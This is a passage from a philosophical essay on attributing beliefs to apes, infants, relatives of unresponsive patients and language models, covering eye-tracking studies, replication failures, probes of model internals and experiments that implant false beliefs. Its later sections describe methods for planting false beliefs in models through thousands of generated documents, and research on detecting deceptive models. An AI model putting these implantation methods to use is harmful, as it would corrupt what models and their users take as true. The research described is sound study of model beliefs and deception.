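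4. The man came out and reached between the two boxes for six seconds, while the eye tracker recorded where the ape looked.

An ape that had learned the barrier was opaque should think the man hadn't seen the object being moved, and expect him to search the first box. An ape that had seen through the mesh should think he knew the object was gone, and have no particular expectation about where he would search. An ape that relied only on rules about how people behave should look in the same places whichever barrier it had experienced, because the video was the same. The apes' motives were also the same, since they could sip juice throughout, wherever they looked.

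Kano and colleagues scored each ape by subtracting the time it spent looking at the second box from the time it spent looking at the first, and dividing by the total. An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The apes that knew the barrier as opaque favoured the first box (P = 0.019), while those that had seen through it showed no significant preference (P = 0.42). The difference between the groups was significant (P = 0.033).

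This is the predicted pattern, but the evidence for it is modest. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The researchers also recorded which box each ape looked at first, and the groups didn't differ on that measure (P = 0.46). However, 11 apes that had not taken the matching version of the 2016 test averaged 0.52 with the opaque barrier, close to the 0.65 in that test, which supports the result.

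### What the barrier test leaves open

In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 18-month-old infants, using blindfolds, and Heyes raised three objections to it. Infants who knew that they could see through the blindfold might have been less distracted by it, and so more likely to notice the toy's removal. The blindfold's cloth might have reminded infants of cloth at home. The experimenter might have acted differently when introducing the two blindfolds. Kano and colleagues planned for all three objections. Both groups of apes paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements, the cloth was unfamiliar, and the same experimenter at each site performed the same actions for both groups.

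A harder objection to answer is that the apes may have learned only that one barrier blocks a straight line between a face and an object and the other doesn't. They could then have used the rule that people look for an object where it was when they last had a clear line of sight to it. Kristin Andrews had suggested that an animal given the goggles might instead learn only what someone can and can't do with them on. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't exclude the line-of-sight explanation, but reply that the apes were at least applying to someone else what they had learned about a barrier's effect on themselves.

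How much this matters depends on what it takes to think that someone can see. If that thought requires an inner representation of seeing, an ape that tracks only clear lines of sight doesn't have it, even if the ape never makes a wrong prediction. A dispositionalist may accept that the ape has the thought once it uses lines of sight flexibly enough, with unfamiliar barriers, competitors and mirrors.

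The results also depend on what the animals are trying to do. In a 2015 study by Katja Karg and colleagues, chimpanzees were no more likely to follow the gaze of a person in a see-through mask than that of a person in an opaque one. But when they had to steal food from a competitor, they chose to do so behind the screen they knew to be opaque. With only the gaze-following task, the researchers might have concluded that chimpanzees lack an ability they seem to have.

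### Infants and failed replications

Much of the work on apes copied experiments on infants, and some of those experiments have not held up well. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published the most influential one in 2005. Infants of 15 months watched an actor hide a toy, which then moved to another hiding place, sometimes while she was away. When she had missed the move, the infants looked longer if she searched where the toy was than if she searched where she had left it. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on her false belief.

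Looking time is an indirect measure of surprise, and other things also affect it. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* proposes that infants become more interested in whatever the actor is attending to, and so remember one hiding place better than the other.

Victoria Southgate and colleagues followed in 2007 with a test of where infants look before someone acts. They tested 20 infants, aged about 25 months, in two groups of ten. The experiment had two versions, one of which separates belief attribution from the much simpler habit of looking at the last place the object was.

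| Version | Where the agent thinks the object is | Where the object last was before its removal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the object move to the second box but misses its removal | Second box | Second box |
| The agent misses both the move and the removal | First box | Second box |

Both explanations predict looks at the second box in the first version, but only the habit does in the second. Kano and colleagues report that recent attempts to repeat the experiment with infants and adults mostly succeeded with the first version and failed with the second. In some of these attempts, people looked reliably at the second box in both versions, as the habit predicts. The apes were given the second version and looked at the first box, so this habit can't explain their result.

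Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) couldn't reproduce the looking-time results with 18-month-old infants. When the agent had a false belief, the infants seemed to have no clear expectation about what she would do. Powell's team suggested that infants this age may track whether someone knows where an object is, without representing what she believes when she is wrong.

*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* also failed to reproduce the original finding. In that study and in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018), participants often didn't look ahead reliably even in the warm-up trials, when the agent had no false belief. If infants aren't predicting anything, their looks can't show what they base their predictions on.

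ManyBabies, a large group of laboratories, has therefore started again with an easier question. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a preprint, tested whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is and when she doesn't. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, though they looked ahead successfully in the pilot studies.

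Lucie Zimmer, who worked on the project, describes the toddlers' results in more detail in her doctoral thesis. Toddlers looked in advance at the target's location when the agent knew it, and looked there even more when she didn't, although they should then have had no preference. They may have been looking where they themselves knew the target was. Zimmer thinks the videos may explain this result, because the timing differed between the two conditions and the task may have been too demanding. Other research suggests that children of this age do notice what people know. If the videos are not the problem, the earlier claims about infants and false beliefs will be even harder to defend, because they concern younger children and a more difficult ability.

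The failures with infants don't refute the result with apes, but they are a reason to repeat it in more animals, because the method is nearly the same and the groups were small.

### Morgan's canon

When two explanations fit the same experiments, some psychologists prefer the one that attributes simpler mental abilities to the animal. They appeal to Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Morgan's dog Tony, for example, used to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him put his head through the railings in various places until the latch happened to lift, and had seen him gradually get quicker at it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood how latches work.

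If we applied the canon to the son, we would have to say he visits out of habit unless something he did could only be explained by a belief.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that Morgan's canon is not a good general rule. We can credit an animal with a mental state it lacks or deny it one it has, and the canon protects us only from the first mistake. That would be sensible if the first mistake were more likely or more harmful, but this would need evidence and might be true only of some species. In Tony's case, Morgan's own observations would have favoured trial and error even without the canon.

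The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that which explanation is simpler depends on what we count. This affects a common defence of Morgan's canon, that lower explanations are simpler. By one count, Penn and Povinelli needed at least nine separate rules about behaviour to explain the chimpanzee experiments available at the time. Those who credit chimpanzees with mind-reading say that a single ability to work out what others see is simpler.

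Needing fewer links between cues and responses doesn't show that an ape has beliefs about minds, because a single state in the middle reduces the number of links whether or not it is about minds. Suppose three cues (an open eye, a turned head, a clear view) each affect three responses (taking food, hiding, following). An ape with a direct link from every cue to every response needs nine links. If all three cues feed into one state, "it can see me", and that state affects all three responses, the ape needs six. It also needs six if the state in the middle is "there is a clear line from its face to mine".

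Sober has also discussed an evolutionary argument that points the other way. If humans and chimpanzees behave alike, and humans do so because they attribute mental states, then a shared inherited ability requires fewer evolutionary changes than separate routes to the same behaviour. But Povinelli thinks humans inherited the old rules about behaviour and later gained the ability to reinterpret them in terms of minds. On his account, the shared behaviour evolved once and only one further change is needed, so counting changes doesn't decide between his account and a shared ability to attribute mental states.

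The evolutionary argument is more relevant to the son. Nobody doubts that humans can have beliefs about people, so we have no reason to start by assuming that he acts from habit alone. We still need evidence that he holds any particular belief.

### Looking for characteristic errors

Two mechanisms that give the same right answers may go wrong in different situations. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggest that infants and some animals have a minimal theory of mind, with which they record which object an agent has encountered and where the agent last encountered it. This is enough to pass a test in which an object moves while the agent is away, but it doesn't amount to understanding that the agent has a view of the world that could be wrong in many ways.

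A minimal theory of mind is predicted to fail when the agent is mistaken about an object's identity. Suppose an ape knows that a toy robot is red on one side and blue on the other. A woman who doesn't know this sees a red robot go into a box, then sees a blue robot come out and roll away. She will think the red robot is still in the box. An ape that can attribute this belief to her should expect her to look for it there. If the ape only records where she last encountered the robot, it should instead expect her to go after the robot that rolled away, because the ape is tracking a single robot, which she has just watched leave.

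Kano and colleagues say they would need this test to tell whether apes attribute real beliefs. Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (*Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, 2024) report a related limit in toddlers' reasoning about how the same thing can look different to two people, such as a figure that one sees as a 6 and the other as a 9.

Errors like these are useful because a critic can't explain them as easily by adding another rule. An animal that passes every test involving places and fails every test involving identities shows a pattern that the minimal theory predicted in advance. A single failure shows much less, since the animal may have been bored or confused.

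The son's errors could also be informative. If he counts his mother as a person because of a tacit biological theory, it shouldn't matter whether he can see her face. If he is responding to her face, his impression that she is a person should weaken when bandages cover it, and a lifelike wax figure in the next bed might briefly give him the same impression.

### Caregivers before and after a brain scan

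Unplanned events sometimes separate rival beliefs. If a woman looks after her husband because she thinks he is aware, news about his awareness should affect what she does. If she does it because she thinks his living body makes him a person, or out of loyalty to the man he was, the news needn't make much difference to whether she looks after him.

*Caregiver reactions to neuroimaging evidence of covert consciousness* (Peterson, Webster and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews conducted in 2015 and 2016 with 12 Canadian caregivers of 11 patients. The patients were taking part in research that used functional MRI and EEG to look for hidden awareness. Ten had disorders of consciousness, and one was locked in, meaning he was conscious but almost completely paralysed. The team interviewed the caregivers before they heard the results, and all but one again within two months afterwards. Three patients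 showed clear signs of hidden awareness.

One of these three was a 36-year-old man whose brain was injured when he was a teenager. After the scan, his father started talking to him as an adult. "He doesn't want to be talked to like a teenager," the father said. But he also said he had believed all along that his son understood, so the scan changed his idea of who he was talking to, not his belief that his son was aware. A record of the father's visits would probably not have shown the change, but a nurse who listened to him would have learned that the way he spoke depended on what he thought his son could understand.

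Another of the three patients had been in a vegetative state for 22 years, and the patient's mother was glad to have something to tell people who had been "a little dubious". She too seems to have already believed the patient was aware. The third patient's wife was happy about the result but found it hard to explain to the family. Her in-laws took "there was brain activity" to mean "he's waking up tomorrow". This is a problem for the test, because good news about awareness can also raise hopes of recovery. If the in-laws had started visiting more, we wouldn't have known whether they came because they believed he was aware or because they hoped he would recover.

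The results for most of the other patients were uninformative, and their caregivers reacted in different ways. One husband said he had known "from day one" that the tests would probably find nothing, but before the scan he had wanted to know what his wife was thinking and whether her brain responded to his voice or to songs. He may have been hedging, as Tim did. A wife who was certain that doctors had misdiagnosed her husband rejected the result. "What they do in research is not final, right?" she said, and argued that her own methods, including acupressure and smells, got more response from him than the laboratory's did.

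Nobody who received evidence of awareness disputed it, while some of those whose relatives showed none questioned the tests. A negative result is weak evidence, so their doubts need not have been wishful thinking. Suppose a conscious patient has a 62 per cent chance of showing nothing, the rate that Bodien and colleagues found among patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and an unconscious patient always shows nothing. A negative result should then lower the probability of awareness from 50 per cent to only about 38 per cent. The wife could reasonably have continued to believe that her husband was aware, even if her confidence in acupressure was misplaced.

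The most revealing remark came from a mother whose son's results were unusable because he had moved too much. She learned that one of the tests used sound from the thriller *Taken*, and worried that something violent or vulgar might have been "agitating him inside". The researchers say the clip contained no violence or profanity. Her worry makes sense only if she thought he was, or might be, aware. Someone who cared for him only out of respect for his body or his past would have had no reason to wonder how the clip made him feel.

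The study can't show how often care depends on a belief about awareness. The best test would be a family that had accepted that the patient was unaware and then learned otherwise, but none of the three caregivers with positive results clearly fits that description. Families had agreed to the research, and many knew the laboratory from press coverage, so they may have been more hopeful than most. The team also relied on what caregivers said they did, and had no comparison group of families still waiting for results.

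Researchers could create such a group by telling some families later than others, but the delay would be hard to justify. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* finds a strong ethical case for routinely telling families about results that bear on consciousness, with proper counselling.

### Five further tests for relatives

The table applies the procedure to five rival explanations of the son's care. The last column shows which tests researchers could ethically arrange. For the others, they would have to wait for the circumstances to arise or ask him what he would do.

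| Test | She is aware | She is present though unaware | She is gone, but might not be | She is gone, but her past wishes matter | He acts from love or custom | Could researchers arrange it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence: a scan shows that she is aware | Little change | Starts trying to comfort her and keep her company | Does more, with less doubt | Starts asking what she wants now | Little change at first | No. They can report a real result but not invent or withhold one |
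| Cost: she moves two hours away | Finds other visitors so that she isn't lonely | Checks that staff treat her with respect | Cuts back early if his doubt is small | Makes sure staff keep to her old standards | Visits less, or goes on regardless | No, but homes do close and families move |
| Past wishes against present comfort: she would want her chin plucked, but it makes her grimace | Stops | Carries on if he thinks it is a reflex | Stops, in case it hurts | Carries on | Does what feels kind or usual | No, because it might hurt her |
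| Unfamiliar case: a stranger, unaware since birth, whom nobody visits | No clear prediction | Counts the stranger as a person, unless his theory is relational | Wants staff to treat the stranger well, in case | Sees no past wishes to respect | No clear prediction | Yes, as a question |
| Conduct when nobody is watching | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same if from love, less if for appearances | No, since it would mean spying on them both |

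A son with no settled view should give mixed results, perhaps stopping when she grimaces one day and carrying on the next.

Making visits harder for the son is the weakest test if we only count his visits, because the point at which he stops depends on how much he values them as well as on what he believes. We learn more from what he arranges in his place. A son who pays a student to read to his mother probably thinks she might be listening, while one who pays for a better hairdresser may not.

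The grimace test works only if the relative thinks the grimace could mean pain. R.S. was sure her husband's face showed dislike, although everyone told her otherwise, so she would presumably have stopped. An observer would need to find out how the relative interprets the grimace before watching what they do.

Only the question about the stranger helps identify the son's theory of personhood, because the biological and relational theories disagree about a living patient with no family ties. His answer would be stronger evidence if he also acted on it, for instance by objecting when staff talked over such a patient in the next bed.

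## Inferring what a language model believes

Unlike apes and infants, a language model can answer questions about its beliefs in fluent English, but it is unclear how much evidence its answers provide about what it believes.

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how it works. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network transforms these lists in a series of layers and then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Who directed Fight Club?", the token "David" might get a high probability. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, an algorithm adjusts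 billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the predictions closely match text from the internet. Developers then usually train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant.

### Why models are harder to interpret than people

We usually know roughly what other people want, because we are people too. But we don't know whether training has given a language model any desires, let alone which ones. If a model tells a user that his business plan is sound, it may have judged the plan to be sound, or it may say so because its training rewarded answers that please users.

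We can also compare a person's words with his deeds. If a man says the ice is safe but won't step on it, we treat his refusal as the better evidence of what he believes. When a model outputs a statement that the ice is safe and then a command for a robot to cross it, both are strings of tokens from the same process. The command may have real consequences, but the model isn't in danger if the ice breaks. Agreement between its words and its deeds therefore tells us less about its beliefs than it would for someone who had to take the risk himself.

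A model can also write as almost anyone, such as a son who is sure that his mother hears him and then a doctor who is sure that she doesn't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* because they want clear examples of models deceiving people. Researchers often produce such examples by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, but the model may only be playing a deceiver, without trying to make anyone believe anything. The prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere in that conversation. Smith et al. conclude that attributing beliefs to current models is difficult at best, and possibly underdetermined.

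What a language model believes may also be indeterminate. We can find out what an actor believes when he is offstage, but a model's usual manner as a helpful assistant is itself a product of training and could simply be the role it has practised most. If nothing makes one role the model's own, there may be no fact about which role's beliefs are the model's.

### The interpretationist case for model beliefs

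For an interpretationist, these difficulties don't rule out beliefs. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's summary of the view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing them to it. It doesn't matter that a model is made of silicon, or that it learned by predicting text.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare this explanation with a rival they call bibliotechnism, which is based on the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On the rival view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own. Its text can have meaning, but only because the human text it draws on does. For example, a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original does, even if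 nobody meant to copy it.

Models often write sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is compatible with bibliotechnism. They imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names, so that "Shakespeare was born in 1564" becomes "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The program has no beliefs, but the new sentence, though false, is meaningful because its words and grammar come from human text. So a model's ability to write new sentences isn't enough to show that it believes anything.

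Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. A model can apparently make up a name for something new and use it to refer to that thing. The name can't get its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing. This is easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions, whereas a bibliotechnist needs a more complicated explanation that predicts less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should count these cases as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

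This argument supports only the claim that language models have some beliefs, and we would need other evidence to find out which ones. It also depends on the lack of a good simpler explanation for the models' behaviour. A ticket machine at a delicatessen gives each new customer a new label, but nobody thinks it has beliefs, because a one-line rule predicts everything it does. Nobody has a rule nearly as short for a language model.

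### Doubts about degrees of confidence

Researchers often make more precise claims, for example that a model is 75 per cent confident in an answer. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean this literally, as a claim about a state of the model that helps to explain what it does. They think it is plausible that models have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual ways of measuring confidence would work even if models had it. Researchers use three main methods:

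- They ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it answers with a number.
- They ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers. If 95 are "David Fincher", they infer a confidence of about 95 per cent.
- They ask whether it is true or false that Fincher directed the film, and look up the probability that the model gives to the token "True".

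Language models generate answers by random sampling, so the same request for a probability may produce 75 per cent now and 90 per cent a minute later. Repeating the request helps, but the results then depend on settings that the user chooses.

One such setting is the temperature, *T*. The network gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

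*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.75 and "No" with probability 0.25, odds of 3 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so "Yes" rises to 0.9. Doubling it takes the square root of the odds, so "Yes" falls to about 0.63. Changing the temperature gives the model no new information about the film, so its confidence should not have changed. Users can also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, and a strict enough restriction will produce the same answer every time.

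Keeling and Street take seriously the reply that we should use a temperature of 1 and unrestricted sampling, because those settings reflect the probabilities that the model learned in training. They object that we still have no account of how the model's confidence would reliably show up in how often it gives each answer. People's confidence doesn't show up this way. A man who is 75 per cent sure that Fincher directed the film will name Fincher every time we ask, rather than three times out of four.

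Using a token's probability to measure a model's confidence in a claim has a similar problem, because a token is a piece of text and the same claim can be worded in several ways. "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "the man who made *Seven*" all name the same director, but a model divides its probability among them.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

A better approach is to look for a pattern across many different answers, as an interpretationist would. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asks whether an observer can infer a single degree of belief from a model's answers to some questions and use it to predict the model's answers to others.

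They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a real patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to find the werewolves among them, and has to judge whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and has to judge which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

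For every case, Smolin and Wilder put sixteen separate questions to the model. The table shows the versions for kidney disease.

| Kind of question | How many | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3 | Give a probability, choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or choose a range |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening the patient or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the chance of disease is at least, say, 20 per cent |
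| Decision with costs | 4 | Screen or not, given that missing the disease is, say, four times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that, say, wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |

The last three kinds of question come in matching sets. If *p* is the chance of disease, the bet in the table is worth taking when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. The version with costs gives the same cut-off. Someone who follows the instructions and cares only about the average result should therefore give the same answer to all three. This partly solves the problem of unknown desires, because the question specifies how much each outcome is worth. The answers can show whether the model adopts those values.

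The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease.
2. Link *z* to each kind of answer by a simple rule. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of "yes" are α + β × (the log-odds of *z*), where β is positive. A higher *z* can therefore only make "yes" more likely. For the reported probability, the average answer is *z* itself.
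3. Estimate these rules from about four-fifths of the cases, separately for each model and domain.
4. In each remaining case, infer *z* from the three likelihood answers and predict the thirteen decisions. Then do the reverse.

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions with the concordance index, which measures how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases in which the model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the most capable models, the index was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

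The best models also remained predictable when the rules came from other domains, or when they came from two ways of stating the values (thresholds and costs, for example) and the test used the third. In these harder tests, predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. This is stronger evidence of something like a belief, because the observer has never seen the model answer that kind of question and must predict its answer from the probability it assigns to the disease and the stakes given in the question.

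The results also bear on Keeling and Street's worry about asking a model for a number. For the best models, the single reported probability gave the observer over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The number is still drawn at random, but in these cases the randomness seems to do little harm.

Weaker models were less consistent in how they acted on their estimates. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this, so the inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean the models lacked a stable estimate. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

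### What the hidden number might be

Smolin and Wilder admit that a single number could encode any behaviour if there were no limits on the rules linking it to the answers. Suppose a model answers the thirteen decisions by tossing coins. We could write its answers as the digits of a number such as 0.1011001010011, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and give each decision a rule that picks out its own digit. The number would then fit every answer but have nothing to do with kidney disease. Armstrong and Mindermann's odd explanations work in much the same way, since they attribute all the behaviour to a planner whose output doesn't depend on what the person wants.

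The test has two safeguards against this. First, the observer has to predict answers he hasn't seen, and in the coin-tossing case knowing twelve digits would not help him predict the thirteenth. Second, a higher number must always make "yes" more likely, which gives the number roughly the role that a belief has in decision theory. Smolin and Wilder tried looser rules, and also two hidden numbers per case, but neither improved the predictions.

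The number could still stand for something other than a belief about the disease, such as how ill the patient looks or how many risk factors the profile mentions. Similarly, the ape could track whether there is a clear line between a face and an object without any idea of seeing. An interpretationist may not see this as a problem if the predictions are correct, but someone who takes beliefs to be inner representations will want to know what the number corresponds to inside the model.

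It is also possible that the model has no opinion about the patient until someone asks. It is told to write out its reasoning before answering each of the sixteen questions, so it could work out much the same estimate from the same profile each time. A calculator gives the same answer to 17 × 24 every time without having held a view beforehand. A dispositionalist might count a reliable tendency to reach the estimate as a belief, just as we say that people believe many things they have never thought about. Thirteen of the answers are "decisions", but they are multiple-choice answers, and no patient is screened as a result. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

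The test also deals only with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has kidney disease, where a blood test could settle the bet. No later discovery would settle a bet on a sophisticated belief, such as a claim about what makes someone a person. A model's degree of confidence that an unaware patient is a person also can't show which theory of personhood its answers are based on, any more than a relative's plain "yes" can.

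### Who the believer is

Thousands of people may be talking to the same model at once. If one of these conversations leads to the conclusion that Jamie is a werewolf and another to the conclusion that he isn't, it is not obvious what believes what. David Chalmers, Patrick Butlin and other philosophers have discussed several candidates:

- the model, meaning the trained weights that all the conversations share;
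- the instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation;
- the persona, meaning the model while it plays a particular character.

To compare the model with the instance, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each domain and had a model reason about each case five separate times, without asking it for a number. They then started five separate conversations from each piece of reasoning, and in each one the model had to give a probability. That made 25 probabilities for each case, or 750 per domain.

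Differences in the reasoning that preceded an answer typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case. The rest was variation among answers that followed the same reasoning. If beliefs belonged only to the weights, it shouldn't matter which reasoning came before the answer. Evidence from a different line of reasoning about the same case usually still helped an observer predict the model's decisions and likelihood answers, but evidence from the same line was generally better, sometimes by a lot.

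So a good deal of what we might call the belief forms during the conversation. The weights matter more than "half" suggests, though, because that figure leaves out differences between cases, on which separate conversations can agree. The result also comes from only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and neither is among the most capable. Still, it is a warning against using a new conversation to check whether a model meant what it told a particular user. The new conversation runs on the same weights but lacks the context in which much of the belief may have formed.

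The experiment didn't test personas. If a user asks a model to play a doctor who thinks doctors overdiagnose kidney disease, its sixteen answers might all be consistent with a low probability of the disease. An observer could predict them by attributing a low degree of belief to the model, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had changed its mind. It would help to ask about the same patient after the role-play ends. If the low estimate disappears, it belonged to the character, but if it remains, the role has changed what the model goes on to treat as true, at least in that conversation.

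### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can't look inside the son's head, but they can record every number a language model computes. Many have used these records to look for beliefs directly. They give the model several hundred statements, some true and some false, and record the activity of one of its layers for each. Then they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity which statements are true. If the probe also works on statements it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about truth.

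The information a probe finds in a model needn't be a belief. Tree rings contain information about past rainfall, but trees have no beliefs about the weather. Keeling and Street similarly point out that a probe might detect an attitude other than belief. If a model had desires, and tended to want things more when they were true, a probe could predict truth from the strength of those desires.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also object to probes on practical grounds. When they retested two well-known methods, the probes failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to their negations. A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" as true but fails when the sentence contains "not" has probably learned something about the wording of its training examples.

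In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. Roughly, they are:

- accuracy: the state should generally match the facts;
- coherence: it should respect logical relations, so that a claim and its negation don't both register as true;
- uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and medicine;
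- use: the model should draw on the state when it produces its answers.

A probe that works well on one set of statements shows little more than accuracy. It may have found a pattern that fits the truth of thousands of statements but that the model never uses. The condition that the model must use the pattern corresponds to Quine's distinction between a rule that fits behaviour and a rule that guides it. Researchers can test this condition by changing the pattern and seeing whether the model's answers change with it.

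### Implanting a false belief

Another approach is to try to give a model a belief and then check whether the new belief behaves like the model's other beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). It used false claims because a model can't have learned them in its original training.

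Slocum's team mainly relied on training a model further on invented documents. For each claim, another model wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and similar texts that took the claim for granted. The team mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The false belief usually began to show after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For comparison, the team also tried stating the claim in the prompt and changing specific weights that store facts about the subject, but the weight changes consistently worked badly.

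One group of tests measured whether the trained model applied the claim to other topics. The team asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The trained model generally used the false temperature, but a model that had only read the claim in its prompt did too, so these tests don't distinguish believing a claim from going along with it.

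The prompted and trained models differed more under pressure. The team told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the trained ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference to the trained models.

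Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that the claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They take this as a sign that the trained model isn't simply pretending. The result shows that the trained model behaves differently from one told to pretend. But training could in principle produce a model that keeps up a pretence under pressure, and these tests would not expose it.

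How well the method worked depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in most of the later results. Absurd claims sometimes produced inconsistent behaviour. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). It used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A person who behaved like this would be a good example of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

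### What probes found in the trained models

Slocum's team then looked inside the model with a standard probe, trained on ordinary facts. The probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. However, it did the same for claims that the model had only read in its prompt, which the model often abandoned under pressure. If giving up a claim so easily means that the model never believed it, the probe was not detecting belief.

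The team also built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and looked for any single pattern that could separate true from false.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the stricter probe detect that it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
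| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

We cannot safely infer from the probe that the model believed the claims it did not flag, or that the model secretly disbelieved the others. The invented documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have responded partly to how normal a statement was. A model could believe a claim and still register it as unusual. The team had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions that the probe did not flag were often close to what the model would have expected anyway, which made them the easiest to implant.

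### Newer experiments

Some attempts to implant beliefs have not changed what models do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training a model on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. After training, the model expressed different attitudes when researchers asked directly about these subjects, but its behaviour on related tasks did not change. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did affect the model's behaviour on a later task.

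The difference in tasks may explain the apparent contradiction with Slocum and colleagues' results. Anyone who programs an oven has to choose a temperature, so a false belief about temperature will show regardless of the programmer's goals. A belief about factory farming affects someone's recipes only if they also care about animals. The results fit both the possibility that the model believes the claims without caring about animals and the possibility that it has learned only what to say when someone raises the subject.

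In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid training a new model for every false belief. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, each with its claim in a special tag at the start, hoping it would then believe any new claim that appeared in the tag. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, because models often do what a prompt implies while making clear where the idea came from. In one test, the original model went along with the false claim in 30 per cent of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent.

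On simple questions about claims the model had never seen in training, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. But the trained model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on a single claim when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

The single-claim models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained on thousands of claims kept most of that ability. So part of what looks like a firm belief in a single-claim model may be a more general loss of judgment about what is real. The main tests used a model with 8 billion parameters. Slocum's team mostly used a far larger one, so their results may not have the same problem.

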